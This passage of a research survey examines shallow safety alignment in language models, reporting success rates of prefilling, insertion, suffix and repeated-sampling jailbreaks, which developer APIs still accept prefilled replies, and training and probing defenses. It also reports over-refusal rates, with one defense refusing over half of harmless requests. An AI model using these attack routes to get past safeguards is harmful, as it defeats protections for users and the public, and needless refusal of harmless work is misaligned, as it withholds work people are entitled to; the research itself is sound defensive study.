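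Shallow alignment may explain these late refusals, in which a model writes harmful instructions throughout its reasoning and then refuses at the first token of its final answer. Ordinary refusal training would have its strongest effect there because the start of the answer is another beginning, like the start of the response. Struppek and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a model might also refuse at that point because it has finally assessed the request.

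GPT-OSS-120B resisted better. With text forced into its reasoning, at least one of 115 attempts succeeded on only 25% of requests, because the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the attack skipped the reasoning and forced the start of the final answer instead, success rose to at least 99%, so the model's protection depended on having the chance to reason. Skipping the reasoning also lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. This loss may not make the model much safer, since many harmful requests need facts more than reasoning.

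Newer safety training has made prefilling harder on GPT-OSS-120B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, but openings written for each model recovered most of the attack's lost success. These openings succeeded on 92.2% of requests for GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning in place, and on 54.8% for Qwen3-Next, where the best general opening had reached 32.4%. Every model in the study was vulnerable to prefilling.

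### From small models to large ones

Prefilling results from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters seem to carry over to much larger open models. Struppek and colleagues found similar success rates at every size within model families that come in several sizes, though in one family of reasoning models the larger versions were easier to attack. The researchers suggest that training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

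This comparison is limited, though, because it uses the share of requests for which at least one of 115 attempts succeeded, and that share is close to 100% for most models. Two models with very different success rates on a single attempt can look identical after 115. The data show that size does not make a model safe from a persistent attacker, which is the more practical point, but they can't show that size has no effect.

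There is much less evidence for the other routes. Qi and colleagues measured the suffix and sampling attacks on one 7-billion-parameter model. The plain-request control suggests that the success of repeated sampling varies widely between large models, from 83% for DeepSeek-R1 to far lower rates for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Lyu and colleagues tested insertion only on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first. GPT-OSS tends to check a request in its reasoning, which could make it harder to redirect in the middle of a refusal, or could make no difference once the answer has started.

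### Developers' rules on prefilling

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls every token of its output, so the developer can't block prefilling. Companies that offer a model only through their own servers can refuse to continue a reply that the user has begun.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, in which a customer writes the start of the model's reply. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response*, online in October 2025, suggested this for skipping preambles, enforcing output formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play, though customers could not combine it with extended thinking. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error if the last message in a request is the start of the model's own reply. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026 (Anthropic, *System Card*, February 2026). Older models still accept prefilled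 text.

Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Anthropic does not mention safety, but its list of former uses includes steering around unnecessary refusals, which is a legitimate use of the same mechanism as the attack.

The limit blocks forced openings and insertions, since both require the model to continue a reply that somebody else has written. It does not block suffixes or repeated requests. A separate change restricts one version of the sampling attack: according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature or the two related sampling parameters, as well as requests with prefilled text. Users can still send the same request many times at the default settings.

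Other developers offer prefilling as a feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a beta option that forces the reply to begin with the user's text, and another field for supplying the reasoning before it. The reasoning field is notable because forced reasoning often worked on DeepSeek-R1. In April 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* described a similar option for the company's Qwen models. A service can still screen requests and replies with separate filters, so offering prefilling doesn't by itself show that an attack on the hosted model would succeed.

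### Jailbreaks with a different cause

Some jailbreaks succeed without any weakness at later positions. An attacker can reword a harmful request, wrap it in a role-play or split it into harmless-looking parts so that the model does not recognize it as harmful. The model then begins to comply at the first token, even though safety training is strongest there, because that training applies only to requests the model recognizes as harmful. Attacks such as fine-tuning also work differently, because they change the model's weights instead of its context.

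Lyu and colleagues' results give a rough comparison of the two kinds of attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks, an optimized suffix succeeded 34.5% of the time. Two attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the request succeeded 7.5% and 5.5% of the time, and a third, which alters the prompt automatically, succeeded on only one request. This model was therefore much easier to push into a compliant opening than to mislead about a request. Other models may differ, since Llama-2-7B-Chat is known for refusing readily, and a stronger rewriting model might find better disguises.

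The two kinds of jailbreak are also hard to tell apart in practice. A rewritten request may hide its purpose, or it may leave the purpose plain and make a compliant opening more likely, and a success rate does not show which happened. Even a well-disguised request usually leads to an answer that looks harmful by itself after a few sentences, and a model could still refuse at that point. Shallow alignment explains why it rarely does, but the initial mistake of starting to answer needs a different explanation.

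## Training methods that reach later tokens

Researchers have tried to reach later tokens by adding the missing training examples, restarting preference training before it stalls, and rewarding recovery from a harmful start. ShallowDefend instead keeps the decision in the early tokens and makes it harder to get wrong.

### Refusals after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues supplied the harmful contexts that ordinary refusal data lack. Each of their safety recovery examples combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model reads the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, then learns to write the refusal from there, even if the harmful text breaks off in the middle of a sentence. The loss is

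$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term covers 256 such triplets. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's ordinary behavior, the second term uses harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, with answers the model wrote before this training. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2. Meta has not released its alignment pipeline, so the researchers started from the already aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of a base model.

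Because the first refusal token is the badly predicted one, the model learns mainly to make the switch, and it practices this at up to 100 different depths. After training, its predictions diverged much more from the base model's at the later tokens of harmful answers. Attack success rates fell as well (in percent):

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
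| Prefilled opening, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The prefilling tests closely resemble the training examples, so the first two rows mostly show that the model learned what it was trained to do. The other rows are better evidence of general robustness, because the training included no suffixes and no unusual sampling settings. Suffix attacks still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, perhaps because the suffix remains in the prompt throughout the reply.

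The trained model also kept more of its safety than the original model when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its safety alignment, although in several cases these attacks succeeded less often than on the original.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

Training with harmful openings does not prepare a model for harmful text that appears after it has begun to refuse. Lyu and colleagues also train on such text, and they look for the place where the model is weakest.

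For each training example, the procedure picks 32 random positions in the refusal. At each one it cuts the refusal off and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. It then scores the result with a per-token version of the margin between harmful continuation and refusal:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\log p_\theta(\text{next } n \text{ harmful tokens}) - \max_{j}\, \frac{1}{|r_j|}\log p_\theta(r_j)$$

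Both probabilities are conditional on the text so far, and the $r_j$ are four short refusal openings. Suppose that after one cut the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.6 and the tokens of its most likely refusal 0.1. The margin is then ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. If the values after another cut are 0.4 and 0.2, the margin is about 0.7. Training uses the first cut because the model is more likely to continue the harmful answer from there.

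The model then learns to write the whole refusal again from its first word. A second loss, on Alpaca instructions, has equal weight. The search takes a fair amount of compute because it scores five continuations at each of 32 positions, or 160 for every example.

Lyu and colleagues compared this with prefix training, their version of safety recovery examples, which always puts 50 harmful tokens at the start. The table gives attack success rates in percent for harmful text of 25, 50, 75 and 100 tokens.

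| Model | Harmful tokens | Insertion attack, prefix training | Insertion attack, insertion training | Prefilling attack, prefix training | Prefilling attack, insertion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25 | 18.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 75 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 34.3 | 5.9 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
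| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 | 18.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 23.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75 | 27.8 | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 35.3 | 10.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 25 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 50 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 75 | 23.3 | 6.3 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 100 | 24.8 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 29.2 |

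Insertion training defends much better against insertions on all three models. Against prefilling, prefix training does better on Gemma by 5 to 7 points at every prefill length. It also does slightly better on Llama-2, though beyond 25 tokens the difference is within the variation between runs. On Llama-3.1 the two are about equal up to 50 tokens, and insertion training does better after that.

Insertion training protects against prefilling better than prefix training protects against insertions. Lyu and colleagues define the sampling so that at least one refusal token always comes before the harmful text, so the insertion-trained model never trains on responses that begin with harmful text. It still resists prefilling nearly as well as the prefix-trained model on Llama-2. The prefix-trained model fails against insertions on 18% to 34% of requests.

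Both methods get weaker as the harmful text gets longer. Prefilling 100 tokens succeeds at least a fifth of the time on every model after either kind of training. Training used exactly 50 harmful tokens, so learning to recover at one depth seems to carry over only partly to greater depths. Varying the length up to 100 tokens, as Qi and colleagues did, might help, but the two papers' success rates are not comparable because they judge success differently.

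These comparisons do not include a model trained on randomly chosen insertion points, so they can't show how much the search for the worst point contributes. Insertion training also reduced the success of other attacks. On 200 HarmBench requests, it cut the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, and the rates of two attacks that rewrite the request from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1% each. But these figures compare the trained model with the original, and further training on plain refusals might also have produced part of the gain.

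### Preference training in stages

DPO's rejected replies include harmful contexts, but its shared weight shrinks as soon as the model separates the two replies in a pair. Kumar and colleagues divide training into three stages and update the reference model between stages. The margin $M$ measures change relative to the reference model, so at the start of each stage the margin is zero and the weight returns to 0.5.

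They also sort the training pairs from easy to hard. The model, before any safety training, answers each request. A small text-embedding model then turns this answer $\hat y$, the safe reply $y^{+}$ and the unsafe reply $y^{-}$ into vectors, and the pair's score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^{+}}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^{-}})$$

A high score means the model's own answer already resembles the safe reply, so the pair is easy. The first stage uses the easiest third of the pairs, and the last stage uses the hardest third. Within a stage, harder pairs are added more and more slowly, so half are available after a quarter of the steps.

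The researchers tested the two ideas separately and together. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of a prefilling attack with 20 harmful tokens.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 |
| Three stages with new references, random order within each | 36.9 | 43.0 | 24.9 |
| One stage, harder pairs added gradually | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
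| Both | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 |

Gradually adding harder pairs with a fixed reference helps about as much as updating the reference, which suggests that the shrinking weight isn't the whole problem. Combining the two methods works best on every model. The combination also produced the strong suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100, and it suppressed them more than standard DPO did at almost every position up to 128, the last one measured.

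Failures remain frequent, perhaps because the training pairs contain no refusals after a harmful start, so the model learns only which wordings to avoid. The test may also exaggerate the failures, because the grader reads the forced text together with what follows and might mark a reply as harmful even if the model recovers. Zhao and colleagues address both weaknesses of DPO by splitting it into two losses, one that trains refusals after harmful openings and one that trains only against harmful replies. The model can then keep learning the refusal even when the refusal already has a large lead over the harmful reply.

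Staged training also helped against attacks that were not in the training data. Their average success rate across three models and five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The improvement was smallest on Llama-3-8B against an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request, where the two methods' results were within one standard deviation of each other.

The quality of the preference data may matter as much as the training method. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular datasets. It judged 82% of the preferred replies in one dataset to be unsafe, and 87% of the rejected replies in the other to be safe. DPO on such pairs can teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs passed the check, and every method in the table used this cleaned set. On a larger and noisier set, staged training lowered the average rate of harmful answers to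 plain requests from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama-3-8B.

### A penalty for failing to recover

For replies whose opening settles the harm score, Young proposes adding a term to the objective that penalizes the model at each position for not starting to recover:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t\in R \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

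$R$ is a set of recovery tokens such as "Sorry", $Q$ is a collection of harmful openings, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma \le 1$ can weaken the penalty at later positions.

Beyond the harm horizon, Young solves for the best possible predictions exactly. If the base model gives recovery tokens a total probability of $p_0$ after some harmful opening, the optimal model gives them

$$p^* = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\right)$$

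The penalty simply adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery. The price is a KL divergence from the base model in that context of $\mu\gamma^{t-1}p^* - \log(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}})$. For a base model that recovers with probability 0.001, the formulas give these values:

| Shift in log-odds | Probability of a recovery token | KL divergence at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
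| 5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 6.4 |

The choice of $\mu$ and $\gamma$ then determines the depth. With $\mu = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, the probability of a recovery token is 0.96 at the first position, 0.48 at position 20 and 0.04 at position 50, and it first falls below 1% at position 74. Doubling $\mu$ delays the fall below 1% by only 34 positions. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no such limit, but the full KL penalty applies at every position, so the total penalty grows with the length of the reply.

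The guarantee requires the base model to give recovery tokens a minimum probability after every harmful opening in $Q$. If that minimum falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the penalty has to rise by 6.9 to have the same effect. Recovery tokens are also only a proxy for a safe response, because the penalty does not depend on what follows them.

Young has not tested the method, and the penalty could be hard to train with. When a model recovers with probability $p$, the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of recovery has magnitude $\mu\,p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for $p = 0.001$ and $\mu = 10$. Qi and colleagues instead use the negative log-probability of the refusal as their loss. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of the first refusal token has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is now that token's probability, or 0.999 for $p = 0.001$. The best possible model under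 Young's objective recovers reliably, but gradient descent may take a long time to find it if recovery is rare at the start.

Young's solution gives the penalty and the KL term equal weight in each context, but the objective averages the penalty over $Q$ and the KL term over the model's own replies. If a harmful opening is 100 times as common in $Q$ as in the model's replies, the penalty counts 100 times as much relative to the KL term as in the solution. After that opening, the trained model should then recover more often and differ more from the base model than the formula predicts.

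An explicit penalty is unnecessary when the reward already favors recovery. Peng and colleagues trained models to recover by starting some training replies from flawed reasoning and scoring only the final answer.

### How much depth is enough

Neither recovery examples nor Young's penalty determines how many tokens a developer should cover. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) use Markov chains to try to find that number. A Markov chain moves between states, and its next state depends only on the current one. A language model is a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far.

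They assume that fine-tuning changes the table of transition probabilities $Q_0$ by a series of shrinking steps, $\alpha\gamma^t B$. The matrix $B$ raises the probability of staying in a refusal state and lowers the probability of leaving it. Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which the steps shrink. They then claim that the probability of staying comes within $\delta$ of 1 if $\alpha$ is large enough and the number of steps satisfies

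$$T > \frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma} - 1$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives 65 for $T$, which is a number of training steps, not tokens. The paper uses "safety depth" to mean the index of a refusal state, and the required number of steps is the same for every index.

The bound also fails in the paper's own example. The probability of staying in a refusal starts at 0.7 and passes 0.99 after five steps. After 65 steps the sum would be about 1.4, which is not a valid probability, so Kao and colleagues rescale the table. More seriously, the theorem concerns leaving a refusal, which base models seldom do once they have started one. To recover from a harmful opening, a model must move from another state into the refusal, and in the example the probability of that transition stays at 0.2 throughout.

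The second result is that several weaker models can replace one deeply aligned model. If the group fails whenever any member fails, each member must be safer than the target for the group, which makes training harder. By the paper's formula, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a single model needs 43 steps to reach a risk of 0.1, while each of five models needs 58. A majority vote can tolerate riskier members only if the group is large and its members fail independently, and models with similar training probably fail on many of the same requests. For a target of 0.1, the formula gives no guarantee for a vote among three models.

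The experiments used models of about two billion parameters, 100 harmful training instructions and a one-billion-parameter model as the judge. On HEx-PHI, Google's Gemma 2B had an average safety score of 0.35 before training, 0.42 after training on ordinary refusals and 0.46 with refusals placed deeper. Rotating the parts of each example so that the refusal appears in different places raised the score to 0.61. Kao and colleagues warn that rotation also makes the model more likely to get stuck in states other than refusal, which could make it less useful, though they did not test this thoroughly. The scores support placing refusals in varied positions but do not show how deep those positions need to be.

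### Strengthening the early decision

Ma and colleagues accept that the opening of a response largely determines the rest, and they use this for defense. Their model first writes a line about the user's intent and a line with its decision, then the reply. They designed this for attacks spread over several turns, in which each message looks harmless by itself and the model may no longer recognize the request as harmful by the time it arrives.

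One method uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the last turn. In one version, the reward is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the conversation is harmful and also writes a reply, and 0 otherwise, so no judge is needed. In the other version, a classifier judges the reply, and the model can also choose to redirect the user to something safe. Half the training conversations are harmless, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

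The table shows the percentage of safe replies, both averaged over five collections of multi-turn attacks and on the hardest collection, a set of jailbreaks written by people.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, human attacks | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 38.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 |
| Instructions only, no training | 66.3 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 46.9 |
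| Trained, reward for the decision | 90.4 | 58.5 | 93.4 | 75.2 |
| Trained, reward from the classifier | 92.9 | 71.1 | 87.6 | 63.1 |

The "instructions only" row uses the prompt from the first version. The best competing method that Ma and colleagues trained on the same data reached 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. Training did not include the human attacks or two of the other collections, so the gains extend beyond the attack styles used in training. When the researchers removed only the decision line, the model became less safe against the human attacks than the original model.

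When the reward is for the decision, the score is settled once the model has written that decision, unless the reply is empty. By Young's analysis, the tokens of the reply should therefore get almost no average gradient, which would leave alignment shallow. Yet the trained models often stayed safe even when Ma and colleagues forced the decision to read "comply", probably because the training at the decision carried over to the reply through shared weights.

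That protection weakened in a further test, in which the researchers forced the decision to read "refuse", then added the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Before training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the safety. The trained Llama model lost its safety more gradually, but the trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one once the harmful text was longer. Ma and colleagues note that such an attacker is outside their threat model, in which the attacker controls only the user's messages. That is a reasonable choice for a service that doesn't let users write part of the reply, but it leaves the prefilling problem mostly unsolved for models that anyone can download.

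### Over-refusal and lost ability

The side effects are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. XSTest and XSB count refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For staged training, the "before" column shows results for standard DPO.

| Training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recovery examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | AlpacaEval win rate | 51.8 | 49.5 |
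| Staged preference training, Llama-3-8B | MMLU accuracy | 59.9 | 57.9 |
| Staged preference training, Yi-1.5-9B | MMLU accuracy | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Staged preference training, Yi-1.5-9B | XSTest refusals | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Early decision, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest refusals | 10.0 | 20.4 |
| Early decision, Llama-3.1-8B | XSB refusals | 30.0 | 54.4 |
| Early decision, Qwen3-8B | XSTest refusals | 7.2 | 26.4 |
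| Early decision, Qwen3-8B | XSB refusals | 15.6 | 56.8 |

The early decision has by far the largest measured drawback. The trained models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, though Ma and colleagues call the increase in over-refusal modest. The models' scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed, but those tests don't use the chat format, so the model never writes a decision line and the defense is inactive.

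The near-zero over-refusal after staged training looks much better, but partly because Kumar and colleagues began with models stripped of their refusals. Standard DPO on the same models also produced almost no over-refusal on XSTest. The researchers repeated the training on ordinary safety-trained models, but these already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so those results don't show much about whether the method makes such models more robust.

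Training on safety recovery examples lowered AlpacaEval scores only slightly, which is encouraging, but AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions and does not test borderline requests. The main results for insertion training include no measure of usefulness or over-refusal.

Training a model to refuse at any point in a reply can also make it break off harmless replies, a problem that short test questions would mostly miss. If the chance of wrongly stopping is 0.01% at each token, the model will break off about 5% of harmless 500-token replies. At 0.1% per token, it will break off about 39%. The risk should be highest in long texts that quote or describe harmful material for a good reason, such as a crime novel or a report on a security flaw, because they resemble the contexts in which the model has learned to stop.

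## Whether the model still recognizes harm at later positions

When a model continues a harmful answer, its internal state may no longer distinguish harmful text from harmless text, or it may still do so without affecting the next token. If the distinction is gone, developers have to teach it with more safety data, but if it remains, a trigger that connects it to a refusal may be enough. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot separate the two cases, because the model complies in both. Contrastive decoding suggests that some preference for refusing survives after four forced tokens, but researchers have to examine the model's internal state to learn what happens after 500.

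### A new turn in the middle of a reply

Chat models read special tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. The tokens that open the model's own turn, called the assistant header, normally appear only at the start of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the header again partway through the reply.

In one version, called rethinking, the software pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation so far. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with it. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. Rethinking needs no training.

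The other version uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state $h$ at one of the inserted header tokens and estimates

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training a probe changes only the weights $w$ and the number $b$, not the language model. The researchers trained each probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful replies, cut to 500 tokens and sampled every 25 tokens. They built probes for chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families.

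In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the very start of the reply. As the reply grew, they became easier to separate at the inserted header but harder to separate at the last token the model had written. Across the model families, probes on the header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out replies and consistently beat probes on the last written token.

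To test the method against prefilling, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then made other models continue those answers from various depths. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B-IT after 500 harmful tokens, as percentages of requests. The XSTest requests are harmless.

| Defense | AdvBench, refused or blocked | HEx-PHI, refused or blocked | XSTest, refused or flagged |
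|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Training on refusals after harmful openings | 58.1 | 47.0 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier | 94.6 | 93.0 | 1.3 |
| Rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |

The probe stayed near 100% at depths up to 2,500 tokens on every model. The last column makes it look better than it is, because the figures for the last four defenses count only alarms from the checks and exclude Gemma's own refusals, which would still occur on 14% of these requests. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of replies.

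It also worked against four attacks that change only the request, cutting their average success rate on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. Training on refusals after harmful openings did little against AutoDAN, one of those attacks, which succeeded 94% of the time with that training and 92% without it.

### What the inserted header shows

Rethinking fits the shallow account better than the name "any-depth" suggests. An inserted header opens a new turn, so the next token is again the first token of a reply, where safety training changed the model most. The refusals show that a model can still refuse after 500 tokens of harmful text if a new turn begins, but not that it was ready to refuse at token 501 of the original reply.

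Individual features inside Gemma 2 support this reading. On one harmful example, the features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became much more active at the inserted header. This is only one prompt, and the tool that extracted the features came from the base model, but the result matches the overlap between harmful and harmless replies at ordinary later tokens.

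The probe's harmful training texts and the harmful openings in the prefilling test both came from a jailbroken GPT model, so part of the probe's near-perfect score could come from recognizing that model's style. The attacks on the request are a better test because Gemma writes the harmful text itself.

On a DeepSeek reasoning model, rethinking produced refusals much less reliably, but the probe still caught nearly all harmful replies. The model's hidden states therefore separated harmful from harmless replies even where a fresh turn did not lead it to refuse. Fine-tuning can also reduce refusals while the probe stays accurate. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, the refusal rate of the Gemma model trained to refuse after harmful openings fell from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens. The probe still caught more than 99% of harmful replies after 1,000 steps.

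### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers often summarize an internal signal as a direction, the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts. They test whether the signal affects the model's behavior by adding the direction to the hidden states while the model runs, which is called steering.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model answered still resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Removing the template tokens after the request cut the rate at which Llama-3-8B refused harmful requests from 96% to 59%, so those tokens contribute to refusal.

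Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harm direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". This is evidence that the model uses the harm signal to judge the request, and not just that a probe can read the signal.

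The effect does not hold for every model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it flipped 23% of replies in an initial test but none in a stricter test that also steered in random directions of the same size.

The separation between recognizing harm and refusing is better established. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also found separate signals for the two in three models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the harm signal stayed easier to read than the refusal signal during attacks spread over several messages. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a harm direction from ordinary conversations still separated harmful from harmless requests when the model received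 them through software tools, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended these measurements from the request to the first 32 tokens of the reply. They examined three jailbreaks. Before the reply began, a role-play prompt weakened the refusal signal, a rewritten request weakened the harm signal, and a request disguised as code weakened both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, both signals returned strongly under the first two attacks and moderately under the third. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to change a reply already under way. However, they took each attack's reading at its peak token, so the signals may be weaker at most other tokens.

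Their remedy trains the two signals to appear together. On a harmful request, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each $p$ measures how closely the hidden state matches a direction and $m$ is the required level. A matching loss covers the first 32 reply tokens. Each term can fall to zero by itself, so the formula does not force the model to refuse because it recognizes harm. Chua and colleagues did find that the two directions became more alike in the layers they trained. Averaged over four jailbreaks, attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both main models, and over-refusal did not rise. But the training also included ordinary refusal texts, and the tests left out prefilling.

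### How early the signal has to act

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested whether a model's internal signal that a request is harmful can still stop a reply forced to begin with "Sure, here is". When this attack made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, a probe still scored those requests as harmful, at 0.91 to 0.98. The high scores are partly automatic, because the forced text comes after the request and cannot change the hidden states the model has already computed.

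Adding the harm direction to the early part of the reply restored refusals in 42% of cases on Qwen2.5-1.5B, about as many as adding it to the whole reply. Adding it to the later part restored only 6%, even at double strength. A random direction of the same size restored about 14% in a related test, so the harm direction helped but did not reliably trigger refusals. Copying in the model's own internal state from a refusal restored 74%.

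The "reply" was the forced opening plus 18 generated tokens, so even its later part falls within the first couple of dozen tokens. If a strong harm signal can barely redirect a reply after ten tokens or so, the weakness is in how the model acts on the signal. The experiments that found this early window used very small models, and nobody has repeated them hundreds of tokens into a reply.

### Reasoning models that lose the refusal

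In some reasoning models, a refusal seems to form and then disappear. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a hidden state whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the model's reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a pattern they call the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

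The drop was traced to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and made refusals more common, so some of the drop comes from the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) similarly found that holding the reasoning text fixed made the model's decision much more consistent across samples, so the decision is not complete before the reasoning starts.

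The probe's high score during reasoning may not reflect an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusal came from AdvBench and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect dangerous topics instead. If so, the model represents the subject as harmful throughout but never forms an intention to refuse. The experiment with the attention heads still shows that something near the end of the reasoning works against refusal.

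The late refusals in Struppek and colleagues' prefilling tests are the reverse case, but the behavior also changes at the boundary between reasoning and answer.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the 700 examples with the largest drops out of about 40,000. Attack success on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 31.2% to 3.0% for the smaller model and from 32.0% to 5.0% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered it to 1.0% and 2.5%. The paper does not report results for 700 randomly chosen examples, so a set that small might work almost as well without this selection.

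In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) reported that removing neurons that support reasoning sharply reduced harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. Wang concluded that later training masks safety mechanisms without erasing them, and that light retraining on harmful requests can reactivate them.

### The training method changes how refusal works

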